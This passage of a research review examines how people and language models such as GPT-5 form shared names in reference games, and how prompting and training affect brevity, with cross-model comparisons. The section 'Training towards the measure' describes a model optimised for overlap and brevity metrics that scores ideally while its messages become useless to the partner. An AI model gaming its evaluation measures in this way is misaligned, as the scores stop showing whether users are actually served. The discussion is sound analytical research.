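| Accuracy, first to last round | 81% → 93% | 56% → 99% | 54% → about 70% |
| Words per description, first to last round | 20 → 6 | 58 → 56 | In between, ending at about 30 |
| Word overlap with the previous round | 0.23 → 0.43 | Highest throughout, ending at about twice the human figure | 0.23 → 0.30 |
| Descriptions based on analogies | 68% | 5% | 24% |
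| Descriptions based on geometry | 12% | 38% | 23% |
| Mixtures of the two | 13% | 57% | 52% |

AI pairs reached 86% accuracy by the second round and had levelled off by the fourth. Mixed pairs improved by about 16 points, slightly more than human pairs, but they started so far behind that they were still getting three in ten figures wrong at the end. The paper says that mixed pairs "consistently failed", which is too strong for pairs that became more accurate, briefer and more consistent.

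People and GPT-5 differed most in how they described the figures. People mostly said what a figure looked like, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 listed triangles and directions. A list of shapes is harder to shorten than an analogy, because any detail might be the one that separates two figures, whereas "skater" still works without the details. This may explain some of GPT-5's wordiness. GPT-5-mini sorted the descriptions into analogies and geometry, and Jones and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall contrast.

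People also changed their behaviour in mixed pairs, using fewer analogies and writing longer messages than they did with each other. Analogies appeared in 24% of descriptions in mixed pairs. Because the partners took turns, people wrote half of these descriptions, so they used analogies in at most 48% of their own, compared with 68% in human pairs. They may have been copying the AI's style, or they may have found that their analogies didn't work.

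The AI was less responsive to its human partners. AI directors with human matchers were the only directors who didn't clearly keep more of a description's wording after it had led to the right figure (p = 0.31). This suggests that the model didn't use evidence of understanding when it came from a person. The result isn't conclusive, because an effect can be significant in one condition and not in another but still be about the same size in both. Jones and colleagues would need to test the difference between the conditions directly.

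The tangram results for mixed pairs also don't give separate accuracy figures for human and AI directors. The overall 70% could reflect 70% accuracy with either director, or 90% with one and 50% with the other. The basket experiment suggests the roles differ, so this breakdown would be one of the most useful additions.

### Why the two studies disagree about AI pairs

AI pairs hardly shortened their descriptions in either study. Their accuracy fell from 92% to 77% in the study with baskets and rose from 56% to 99% in the one with tangrams.

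Some researchers from both teams worked together on the later study to find out why the results differed. They attribute the difference to the prompts, because one team had told the model in general terms to be concise and the other had told it to use one or two words. But the instruction to use one or two words came from the second tangram experiment, and GPT-5's accuracy still rose to 99% in the first without it. The prompts can therefore explain why descriptions shortened in one experiment and not in another, but not why accuracy rose in one team's experiment and fell in the other's when descriptions stayed long in both.

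| | Baskets | Tangrams, first experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Fixed | Swapped after every figure |
| Conversation | Free | One description, no reply |
| Feedback | After each round of 12 | After every choice |
| Finding the target | The director works through a grid in order | The software marks one figure |
| Pictures from earlier rounds | Not shown again | Kept in the model's record |
| Model | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5, low reasoning |
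| Objects the matcher chooses from | 18 | 10 |

The later study used baskets, fixed roles, free conversation and 18 candidates, and accuracy stayed high with GPT-5.2, so these features alone can't explain the fall. The most likely causes are the missing pictures and the misleading instructions. Zeng and colleagues changed both at once and also corrected their software, so it isn't clear which change mattered most. Marking the target probably helped the tangram pairs too, since their directors never had to remember which figure came next.

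Reasoning might have helped, since GPT-5.2 ended at 92% or higher in a handful of extra runs with reasoning turned on, but there were too few of these runs to rule out chance.

Free conversation and the choice of objects probably explain why the basket pairs started so much higher. A thorough description can capture a basket's colour, handle and weave, and a matcher who was unsure could ask questions. The tangrams all resembled human figures in a single colour, and the matcher had to choose after one message. A pair that starts at 92% also has little room to improve.

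Feedback is the best explanation for the rise with tangrams. By the end of the first round, the software had shown both partners the right answer for all ten figures, and the model kept every description and picture in its record. When a director wrote nearly the same 56 words about a figure in the second round, the matcher could find the most similar description in the record and choose the figure that went with it. This strategy would explain the jump from 56% to 86% after one round. It would work poorly in a mixed pair, because a person can't memorise ten long lists of triangles, and people's descriptions change as they get shorter. Withholding the answers until the end of the session would show whether AI pairs can improve without feedback.

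In the pseudo-pair study, Wang and colleagues also had pairs of GPT-5 agents swap roles and gave them the full visual history, but let them ask questions and set reasoning to high. The agents identified the piece in 95% of exchanges. Based on the published totals, they failed in about 4% of the first 20 exchanges of a session and 8% of later ones. Wang and colleagues interpret the later failures as a sign that the agents didn't benefit from their shared history.

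But the exchanges probably failed because an agent broke the rules, not because the pair misunderstood each other. An agent that guessed wrong could try again until it succeeded, so an exchange could fail only if something cut it short. There were 45 failed exchanges in 45 sessions, and each session ended because an agent had revealed a piece's hidden letters. If rule-breaking was the cause, the agents were losing track of their instructions as the session grew longer, which is closer to the AI director that lost its place among the baskets than to a pair that can't agree on a name.

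### Whether pacts are a property of the pair

Jones and colleagues conclude that the ability to form conventions, or conceptual pacts, belongs to a pair rather than to an individual. Human pairs and GPT-5 pairs formed them, but mixed pairs did not. If the ability belonged to individuals, mixed pairs should have succeeded too. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need similar ways of interpreting what they see before they can build on each other's descriptions.

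As a rough estimate, if each partner contributed a fixed amount as director and as matcher, mixed pairs' tangram scores would be halfway between those of human pairs and AI pairs. That would be 68.5% in the first round and 96% in the last, but mixed pairs scored 54% and about 70%. So something about the combination lowered their scores by about 15 points before the partners had much history together, and by about 26 points by the end. The first gap fits the idea that people and the model interpret the figures differently. The wider gap at the end suggests that they also learned less from each other than partners of the same kind did.

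The basket experiment allows a similar check for each role. The table repeats the change in accuracy per round, in percentage points.

| | Human matcher | AI matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Human director | +4.0 | −1.1 |
| AI director | −15.3 | −5.3 |

Replacing the human director with an AI worsened the trend by 19.3 points when the matcher was human and by 4.2 points when the matcher was an AI, so the effect again depended on the combination of partners. But the AI director worsened the trend with either matcher, and only human pairs improved, so the AI's own weaknesses clearly contributed. These figures also include the AI's trouble keeping track of its place, which has little to do with interpretation.

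A more basic objection is that GPT-5 pairs may not have formed pacts at all. Their descriptions stayed at 56 words, and their accuracy could have come from the feedback. The pseudo-pair study weakly supports this objection. If the model doesn't form pacts with anyone, a simpler explanation of the results is that two copies succeed because they describe things in the same way, which a mixed pair can't rely on. The main cause would then be the model's own inability to form pacts, which the similarity between copies would hide.

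The rise from 56% shows that the copies learned something, but they may have learned which figure goes with which long description without agreeing on a name with a particular partner. Introducing a fresh copy of GPT-5 in the last round would help distinguish these possibilities. If the fresh copy had the pictures and feedback but none of the earlier descriptions, and did just as well as the old partner, the pair's history would have contributed little.

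There is also evidence that mixed pairs can build shared names. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) taught an artificial language to people and to Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model. The language had words such as "watopo" for coloured shapes, with no internal pattern at first. Fifteen pairs of each kind then used it over four rounds to pick out a target from four options, and could change the words as they went. Human pairs rose from 52% to 80% correct. Mixed pairs improved to about 66%, well above the 25% expected from guessing but below both other kinds. AI pairs coordinated in the first round and then stopped improving.

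Mixed pairs ended up with words more like those of human pairs. These words were shorter and more varied than those of AI pairs, which often used one word for several things. Kouwenhoven and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was the more flexible partner, the opposite of what happened with the piece numbers in the GPT-4.1 puzzle study.

This task removed most of the obstacles in the other two. The person and the model began with the same vocabulary. The model received each object as a list of its shape, colour and number, so it didn't have to interpret a picture. The software also kept an up-to-date word list for the model and recorded whether the last attempt with each object had worked. These differences make the result hard to compare with those from the basket and tangram tasks, but it fits the idea that a shared starting point helps. It also shows that mixed pairs don't always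 fail, and they can also improve. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2026), models trained for both success and short messages became briefer and more successful with human listeners as the interaction went on.

The claim therefore holds in a limited sense. A pact always involves two partners, and a model's score with a copy of itself is a poor predictor of its score with a person. But some people and some models may still be good at forming pacts with almost anyone.

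A researcher could have each person and each model work with several partners, using new objects each time so that old names didn't carry over. The analysis could then estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the director, the matcher and the particular combination of the two. At least some pairs would have to meet twice, because otherwise the analysis couldn't distinguish the effect of the combination from an unusually good or bad session. If a model did about equally well with most partners, whether people or other models, the ability would belong largely to the model.

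## Changing the model's behaviour by prompting and training

A model that writes 56 words about the same tangram in every round may be unable to write less, or it may not have been told to. A benchmark score depends on the model, its prompt and its training, so reporting only the model's name leaves out part of what produced the score.

To find out whether the prompt or the training is responsible for a behaviour, the researcher changes one and keeps everything else the same, including the objects, the interface and the kind of participant. With an open-weight model this takes four conditions: the model before and after extra training, each with a plain prompt and with a prompt that asks for the behaviour. If only the trained model does well with the plain prompt, the training is responsible. If the model without the extra training catches up as soon as the prompt asks for short names, it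 already had the ability. With a closed model such as GPT-5, most researchers can only compare prompts, because nobody outside OpenAI can undo its training. They should try several wordings of each instruction, because one wording may fail where another would work.

### Early attempts with prompts

In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, on sets of four similar pictures over six rounds. Nobody took part live. When a model was the matcher, it read messages from 54 recorded games between people. These messages got shorter over the rounds, as usual. GPT-4 and Claude ended at 100% correct when they saw the pictures only once, at the start. They could have managed this partly by matching words to picture labels, which never changed in that version. But GPT-4 could also use the history to understand a short name.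 It stayed at around 90% even when the pictures changed places every time, whereas without the earlier rounds its accuracy fell from 87.5% to 83.8% as the messages shortened.

As directors, the models did not shorten their own messages. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote more as the game went on, and the two open models mostly repeated themselves. Hua and Artzi then tried three increasingly explicit instructions:

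| Instruction to the director | Effect |
|---|---|
| Give only as much information as the matcher needs, and consider how that changes over the game | GPT-4 and Claude wrote less, but kept changing their words |
| Make the messages shorter and shorter | Gemini did so too, and all three kept changing their words |
| Also reuse words from earlier messages, and keep the final short version | All three became both shorter and consistent |

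A short message with new words can be harder to use than a longer familiar one, because the matcher has to work out again which picture it means. Hua and Artzi conclude that prompting is probably not the solution, because the only prompt that worked spelled out the desired behaviour for this game. The last row therefore shows that the models could follow a detailed instruction, but not that they adapt to a partner.

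### A humanlike prompt for GPT-5

In their second tangram experiment, Jones and colleagues tried a similar prompt with live participants. They kept the model, its settings and the task from the first experiment, but added instructions to use analogies, keep descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. A description might start as "leaping dancer" followed by a list of shapes, and end as "leaping dancer" alone.

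| | GPT-5, default prompt | GPT-5, humanlike prompt | Human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 39 | 39 | 32 |
| Message length | Long | About the same as human pairs | Short |
| Accuracy | Lowest | Slightly higher | Much higher |
| Word overlap with the previous round | Lowest | No significant improvement | Highest |
| Participants who thought the partner was human | 12% | 59% | 84% |

The prompt had a large effect on length, but its effect on accuracy is doubtful. The reported z value of 1.99 for accuracy gives a p-value of about 0.047, and with three planned measures, Holm's method would require a p-value below 0.025 at this step. Human pairs were more accurate than the pairs with the humanlike prompt, and that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (z = 9.34).

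Message length can't fully explain the poor results of mixed pairs, because the gap remained when the model's messages were as short as people's. Style is also an unlikely explanation, because the gap remained even though analogies made up 53% of the descriptions in this experiment's mixed pairs, compared with 24% in the first experiment's. More than half of the participants thought they weren't working with a machine, so knowing that they were can't fully explain the results either.

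With 39 people, the true rate behind the 59% could be anywhere from about 43% to 73%. Even so, a partner can pass for human fairly often and still be hard to work with, so researchers shouldn't treat guesses about whether a partner is human as a measure of common ground.

The remaining gap fits Jones and colleagues' view that people and the model interpret the figures differently, but there are other explanations. The researchers instructed GPT-5 to shorten its descriptions as the game goes on, whether or not the matcher has understood them, while a person usually waits for some sign of success. However, descriptions under the new prompt kept more of their wording after a success than after a failure, which counts against this explanation. Another possible explanation is that the researchers adjusted the prompt using games between two copies of GPT-5. They chose it because it produced humanlike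 descriptions, without checking that people could follow them. AI pairs did very well with the prompt, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had used those games to choose it.

The prompt may also have helped GPT-5 only with describing the figures. Partners swapped roles after every figure, and instructions about how to describe a tangram don't necessarily help a model recognise what a person means by "ice skater". If GPT-5 was still poor at matching, the pair's combined accuracy would stay low however good its descriptions were. Researchers could check this easily by giving GPT-5 the descriptions from human pairs, and giving its own descriptions to several people. The task allows no replies, so recorded messages would work nearly as well as live ones.

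### Three ways of training the behaviour

Training may produce behaviour that lasts across tasks without a special prompt. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) train models on examples of people shortening what they say. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* uses simulated games that favour short descriptions, provided they work. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) judge a reply by how the rest of the conversation goes.

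| Method | What the training favours | Training data | Test | People in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | A full first mention and short later ones | 2,000 television scripts | Word-card game; answers based on documents | Directors, for comparison only |
| *Success and Cost* | The shortest description that the matcher understands | Games between models | Photo and tangram games | About 120 matchers |
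| Wu and colleagues | Replies that lead to a good result with little reading | Simulated conversations about articles, code and maths | The same tasks with a simulated user; writing a document | 201 users |

### Learning from people's later mentions

Hua and colleagues used a program to find phrases in the scripts that refer to the same thing. For example, "the Seattle Christmas parade" in an episode of *Frasier* later becomes "the parade". From each case they made two versions of a line, identical except that one used the full phrase and the other the short one. Training favours the short version at later mentions. It favours the full version at the first mention, so that the model doesn't start using a short name before anyone knows what it means. They made about 11,000 pairs for later mentions and 10,000 for first mentions.

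The model first learned to put a special marker before anything it mentioned again, with a penalty for changing its behaviour in other ways. It then learned from the pairs, which made the favoured version more likely and the other less likely. Both steps mattered. A model trained only to imitate the favoured lines copied its first description again and again.

The trained models were then tested on a game unlike the scripts they had learned from. Each model, as director, had to describe one of four word cards, such as "dustpan", to GPT-4o-mini, the matcher, without using any of the words on the cards. Over six rounds, Gemma 2 9B shortened its messages by 26% (from 42 characters to 31) and Llama 3.1 8B by 14% (from 48 to 42). Accuracy rose as the messages shrank and ended close to that of the untrained models. New words also became rarer. These results are more convincing because the models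 can't have learned the game in training.

However, no person had to understand the trained models. People served only as directors, to provide a standard, and the descriptions from those included in the comparison were 17 characters long by the end. Hua and colleagues removed 35.5% of the 200 human games because the directors kept changing their descriptions, apparently after misreading the instructions. Leaving out people who don't settle on names makes the average person seem to fit the theory better, even if some of them misread the instructions. In *Success and Cost*, 9 of 30 human directors in the photo game and 6 of 12 in the tangram game also kept changing their wording. A fair comparison should report everyone and show the consistent directors separately.

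The researchers also tested 481 answers in conversations about official documents, where GPT-4o judged which of two answers used the more concise phrase for something already mentioned. It chose the trained Gemma's answer 121 times and the original's 45 times, and nearly all the rest were ties. This shows that the effect of training carried over to another setting, but judging conciseness doesn't measure whether a user would have known what the short phrase meant.

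### Rewarding success and charging for words

*Success and Cost* doesn't use examples of people shortening anything. Its training data comes from games between a director model and a matcher model:

1. The director sees four pictures, the history of the game and a target, and writes four possible descriptions.
2. The matcher, which sees the same history, guesses the target from each one.
3. The program picks the shortest description that led to a correct guess, and marks it as better than every longer description and every one that failed.
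4. It adds one of the four attempts to the history at random and moves on to the next target, until each picture has come up five times.
5. The director then trains on all these comparisons.

Suppose the four descriptions are "red kite on the beach", "red kite", "kite" and "a big kite in the sky", and the matcher understands only the first two. Training favours "red kite" over the other three, including "kite", which is shorter but which the matcher didn't understand.

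This procedure rewards reusing earlier words only indirectly. A short name wins only if the matcher can understand it, which is more likely if the matcher has seen the name before. This makes the reward closer to the purpose of a pact than a reward for word overlap would be.

The researchers then tested a trained Gemma 3 12B as the director with human matchers, who each also played a game with a comparison model. With photos, its messages became 41% shorter over the game, while success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, they became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. In the last round, people chose faster than they did with the comparison models. Part of the time saved must be reading time, but having less to read also reduces people's effort.

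Both parts of the reward were necessary. A model trained only for success was more accurate with people, but it wrote much longer messages and tended to repeat them in full. A model trained only to be brief, tested with GPT-5-mini as the matcher, did little better than chance on photos.

Of the three, this is the best evidence that training can help a model and a person communicate with less effort, because people had to act on what they read. But it covers only one direction, since the model was never the matcher and people couldn't ask questions. People also saw the right answer after every choice, and they had no clear preference between the models in the photo game.

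### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

Wu and colleagues began by observing that ordinary preference training scores one reply at a time. A complete answer therefore looks more helpful than a question, even when the answer rests on a wrong guess about what the user wants. Shaikh and colleagues' results on preference training and grounding acts are consistent with this.

CollabLLM instead estimates what would happen next. For each possible reply, GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a particular goal and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

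Reward of a reply = average of [task success − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement]

Task success compares the final product with a known answer or original document. Length is the amount of text in the conversation, which incurs a penalty set by λ and capped at 1. A language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. In one example, a user asks for code that splits a text file into words. A reply that supplies code at once, but removes common words the user wanted to keep, is rated higher for immediate helpfulness than one that first asks about the details. Asking first gets the higher reward once the simulation runs two or three turns ahead.

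Wu and colleagues also separated the effects of prompting and training by comparing the original Llama 3.1 8B, the same model prompted to ask questions, and the trained model. The trained model's scores below are for the version that kept generating new conversations during training.

| Test with a simulated user | Original | With the prompt | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target article (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
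| Code that passes its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct maths answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The prompt alone achieved about 60% of the trained model's improvement on articles, but only about a quarter of it on maths. A fourth condition, the trained model with the prompt, would show whether the two effects add up.

The 201 participants each wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with one of the three versions. Those with the trained model took 10.4% less time than those with the original and 15.6% less than those with the prompted version, which often asked unnecessary questions. The paper's 17.6% increase in satisfaction matches the gap between the shares of participants who gave their document a top score of 9 to 10 (56.9% against 39.3%). These results show that people liked working with the trained model and finished sooner, but not that they and the model understood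 each other better. One participant complained that the AI asked for information it already had.

A separate test suggests that the training mainly made the model more likely to ask for clarification. It did so on 53% of ambiguous questions and 28% of clear ones, compared with 16% and 10% for the original model. GPT-4o asked much less often (15% and 4%) but was more selective.

The simulated user is another possible weakness. Suh and colleagues borrowed the format of CollabLLM's study and found no benefit for people from training a model with a role-playing simulator. CollabLLM may have avoided the problem because its reward checked the final product against a known answer, while Suh and colleagues' reward came only from language-model judges. The two studies also used models of different sizes, so the reason for the difference isn't clear.

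### Training towards the measure

A measure is weaker evidence of what it was meant to detect once a model has been prompted or trained to score well on it. For example, a director might describe a basket as "small brown basket, twisted handle", then "small brown basket", then "basket". The description shrinks from five content words to one, and the relative overlap is 1.0 each time. By those two measures this is an ideal conceptual pact, but a partner choosing among 12 baskets could not tell from the last message which one was meant.

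Accuracy would expose such an extreme case, though less reliably if the partners get feedback after every choice or the matcher is another model.

Researchers should therefore keep at least one measure out of both the training and the choice of prompt. *CollabBench* (2026) trains agents for cooperative games with simulated players of different personalities, and rewards the agents for efficiency and for responding well to the player's feelings. It reports gains of 19.5% and 24.4% on measures of the same two things. These gains don't show whether human players would make fewer mistakes or need fewer explanations with the trained agents.

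Changing the situation mid-game is a more direct test, because a model that shortens out of habit will then give the wrong result.

| Change during the game | A director with a fixed habit | A director who keeps track of the partner |
|---|---|---|
| The matcher picks the wrong object | Shortens the description again | Returns to a fuller description |
| A new matcher takes over | Keeps using the short name | Describes the object from the beginning |
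| A similar object joins the set | Uses a name that now fits both | Adds the detail that separates them |

When the matcher changes, the model's record should still contain the old conversation, with a clear note that the newcomer hasn't seen it. If the software deletes the record, any model will start again with a full description. Training on television scripts may not be enough to pass this test, because it teaches a model what has already come up in the text rather than who has heard it. The simulated photo games had only one matcher each, so they did not teach the model this difference either. Hua and colleagues leave to future work the case where a model returns to fuller descriptions after confusion.

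Brief messages also make the pseudo-pair control more informative, because GPT-5's turns were so long that real pairs and pseudo-pairs could hardly have differed in how much wording they shared. Wang and colleagues deliberately gave their agents no reason to be brief, which they argue could explain the long descriptions but not why real pairs shared no more wording than pseudo-pairs. Repeating the comparison with a model that writes six words at a time would test that argument. If real pairs still shared no more wording than pseudo-pairs, the short names would probably have come from the prompt or the training rather than from agreement between the partners.

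## Testing whether results hold for other models

The main live studies of the block puzzle, tangrams and baskets each tested one model, and all three were from OpenAI. People have played similar games with only two open-weight models, Llama 3 70B and a specially trained Gemma 3 12B, and both had narrower tasks.

| Task | Model | Reasoning | When the sessions ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block puzzle | GPT-4.1 | None | Before late February 2026 |
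| Tangrams | GPT-5 | Low | 13–24 October 2025 |
| Baskets | GPT-5.2 | Off | Around the end of 2025 |

In December 2026, the leading public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Nobody appears to have published a live matching study of any of them. Poelitz and colleagues wrote that future models would probably behave differently in the puzzle. The newer models are far better at mathematics and programming, but this doesn't show whether they shorten a description once a partner knows it.

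A result from one of these studies might not hold for a new version of the same model, another developer's model, another task, or other people. Each needs its own test, because a model update could fix a problem when the task uses baskets but not when it uses tangrams.

### Newer versions and more reasoning

The most direct comparison of two versions is the later basket study by Zeng and colleagues, which used only AI pairs. Pairs of GPT-5.2 and pairs of GPT-5.5 each played ten sessions with each of two prompts. When the prompt only asked for concise but informative messages, GPT-5.5 pairs averaged 710 words a round, 43% fewer than GPT-5.2 pairs. But neither version shortened its messages much from round to round, so the finding that AI pairs don't economise unless told to still held after the update, although the finding about how much they write did not.

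The second prompt told the director to use one or two words in later rounds. GPT-5.5 then cut its descriptions of all 12 baskets from a total of 59 words to 33, with about 97.5% accuracy. GPT-5.2 finished at 92.5%. The difference is about six baskets in 120, so it could be due to chance.

Changing a model's reasoning setting may affect results as much as changing its version. After the live experiment, Zeng and colleagues tested more AI pairs with a simpler prompt, with more reasoning, and with models from other developers. The table gives the percentage of baskets placed correctly, assuming the paper's labels name the director first.

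| Director and matcher | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 pairs, original setup | 92 | 90 | 84 | 77 |
| GPT-5.2 pairs, simpler prompt | 100 | 83 | 83 | 75 |
| GPT-5.2 pairs, low reasoning | 100 | 92 | 100 | 92 |
| GPT-5.2 pairs, medium reasoning | 92 | 92 | 100 | 92 |
| GPT-5.2 pairs, high reasoning | 92 | 92 | 83 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | 92 | 71 | 75 | 50 |
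| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 | 83 | 83 | 75 | 50 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 25 | 42 | 50 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 33 | 50 | 50 | 63 |

The first row averages 18 pairs, but every other condition ran at most twice. One basket changes the score of a single run by 8.3 percentage points, so the difference between 92% and 100% may be one basket.

The lack of a steady rise in accuracy doesn't support Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning produced no sign of common ground, because a pair that places 11 or 12 of the 12 baskets correctly in the first round has almost no room to improve. In the 2001 recordings that other researchers used to test AI overhearers, human pairs placed every card correctly in all four rounds, so by the same criterion they would have shown no sign of common ground either.

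Accuracy is uninformative here because it is near the ceiling, so the evidence has to come from effort. Zeng and colleagues have a better case on that measure, since they report that the extra pairs stayed wordy and kept repeating their descriptions. The runs with reasoning suggest a narrower conclusion, that GPT-5.2 may have been better at keeping its place in the task. That would prevent the fall in accuracy without making the pair any more efficient. Ten or twenty more runs at one reasoning level would be an easy way to check.

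### Models from other developers

Accuracy was much lower when GPT-5.2 worked with Claude Opus 4.5, and in one case it ended at 8%, close to the 6% or so expected from random choice among 18 baskets. These pairs got only 25% and 33% right in the first round, when no pair had any history to use. Something more basic than building common ground had already gone wrong, so the results don't show that different models can't build it together.

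The prompt is one possible cause of the low score. Zeng and colleagues developed it for OpenAI models and chose GPT-5.2 partly because it followed instructions well. They also did not report results for pairs of two Claudes or two Geminis. If two Claudes had also scored 30%, the cause would be how Claude handled this setup, whereas a score of 90% would mean it was the combination of models.

Results for AI pairs also vary in the tangram task. According to *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026), Zhao and Conwell ran five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through a six-round tangram game. Human pairs improved from 77% to 80%, and the AI pairs did not form shared names the way the human pairs did. Jones and colleagues' GPT-5 pairs reached 99%, so either the model or the details of the game must make a large difference.

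A better comparison gives every model the same descriptions. Wang and Rambow (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, tested eight models as matchers on baskets, dogs and tangrams. They took 536 descriptions from the first rounds of 48 recorded human sessions. GPT-5.4 played the director and answered questions with the human description in front of it. The matcher's starting information varied:

- **Static:** the matcher gets the full description and can't ask anything.
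- **Full:** it gets the same description and may ask questions.
- **Partial:** it gets only the least informative detail, such as a colour that many of the objects share, and has to ask for the rest.
- **None:** it gets no description and can ask only yes-or-no questions.

| Percentage correct | Static | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.5 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8 | 69.5 | 71.4 | 59.7 |
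| GPT-5.4 | 66.1 | 69.4 | 65.5 | 43.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.8 | 65.3 | 54.5 | 37.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56.0 | 60.0 | 58.4 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 48.8 | 50.5 | 44.0 | 23.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47.9 | 49.0 | 37.1 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 33.6 | 35.0 | 35.3 | 21.6 |

Accuracy differed greatly between developers' models, most of all with tangrams. In each model's best condition, GPT-5.5 was 41 percentage points less accurate than the human matchers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was 6 points less accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. Testing only OpenAI models would have suggested that AI can't follow people's descriptions of tangrams. Repeating the live tangram study with a Gemini model would show how much of the mixed pairs' low accuracy was specific to GPT-5.

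The ranking also depended on how much the matcher had to find out. Gemini 3.1 Pro led by about 18 points or more whenever it received some description, but GPT-5.5 did slightly better with none. GPT-5.4 mini beat the small Qwen model by 14 points with full descriptions but lost to it by 8 with none. All the models asked the most questions when they had no description, yet got their worst results. In principle, five well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one object among 18, since five answers can distinguish 32 possibilities.

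The human baseline is probably too high. Wang and Rambow kept only sessions in which people scored at least 80% for the baskets from the live study and 90% for tangrams. That is sensible for collecting good descriptions, but it means the models were compared with better-than-average pairs. Accuracy across all human pairs in the live basket study averaged 80% in the first round, so a model a few points below the selected pairs may be about as good as a typical person.

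In one follow-up to the live studies, models, including those from other developers, generally did better with descriptions written by GPT-5.4 than with human ones. Mixed pairs may therefore have difficulty partly because people describe things in ways that are hard for many models. In a second follow-up, reasoning helped with tangrams mainly when the matcher could ask questions. Medium reasoning then raised GPT-5.4's score from 52% to 61% and GPT-5.4 mini's from 17% to 30%, but each gained only about two points when it couldn't ask. High reasoning added less than one point more in the version with questions. The gains from medium reasoning are another reason not to conclude from a few basket runs that reasoning doesn't help.

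Replacing the GPT-5.4 director with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite barely changed the order of the matchers (rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98, where 1 means the same order). This makes the method useful for choosing models for a live study. Human directors might still produce a different order, since both directors tested were language models working from the same descriptions.

### When different models work together

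Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models on mazes, first alone and then with a copy of themselves. They also tried selected mixed pairs. About 30% of the squares were walls, and a route took seven to nine steps. Partners had up to 50 turns and could make only one move at a time. GPT-4.1 then read each conversation and extracted the agreed route. The score gives credit for getting part of the way:

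Score = (a − b) / a

Here a is the length of the shortest route, and b is the distance still to go from the last valid position. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75.

About half of the models solved nearly every maze when they saw the whole map. Around a third did significantly worse when the same information came as two half-maps. Nearly all did even worse when two copies of the model each held one half. Davidson and colleagues call this last drop the collaboration gap. It was especially large for distilled models, which are trained to imitate a larger model. Grok-3 mini, a small model that its developer reportedly did not distil, did better than the larger Grok-3.

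The opening messages help explain the differences. OpenAI's o3 began by numbering the rows and columns, listing every square it could see and asking about particular hidden ones. GPT-4.1 mini just said that it could move right from its symbol and asked what its partner saw. In a larger sample of conversations, pairs that agreed on things like the start and the goal tended to score higher.

| First to speak | Second to speak | Average score |
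|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 |
| o3 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | o3 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 |

Speaking order mattered because partners copied each other's style. When GPT-4.1 mini opened with a vague suggestion to move right, o3 stopped trying to piece together the whole map and planned one step at a time.

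These results also count against a simple version of the idea that partners of the same kind work best together. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.48 with a copy of itself and 0.86 when Gemini 2.5 Flash opened the conversation. Copies disagreed less often, but their agreement didn't help when both were wrong. Grok-3 mini was a good partner partly because it objected to mistakes. In one exchange it pointed out that Gemini had misread its own map, and Gemini checked and agreed. However, the mazes were made of text symbols, which partners have less room to interpret differently than tangrams.

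Davidson and colleagues then tried a remedy they call relay inference. A strong model exchanges messages with a weak one for a few turns, then a second copy of the weak model replaces the strong one. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. o3 had access to only half the map when it wrote that message, so it couldn't have given away the route. It helped less the longer the weak models had talked before it joined.

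This may not work with people, who might ignore a long message about rows and columns. But a live study could easily test it by having the AI open some sessions with a short proposal for how to name things. Researchers should at least record who speaks first. The director normally does in the basket task, so an effect of speaking first could be mistaken for an effect of the role.

### Other tasks

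A small change in the task can make the same model look very different. Shi and colleagues returned to the mazes in October 2026 with GPT-5 and three smaller OpenAI models (GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano). Their agents sent each other either a proposed move or a probability for every possible move. Two agents may both propose moving right when one is nearly certain and the other is almost guessing, and only the probabilities show this difference. The probabilities help only if they are calibrated, meaning that moves given a 70% chance of being correct are correct about 70% of the time.

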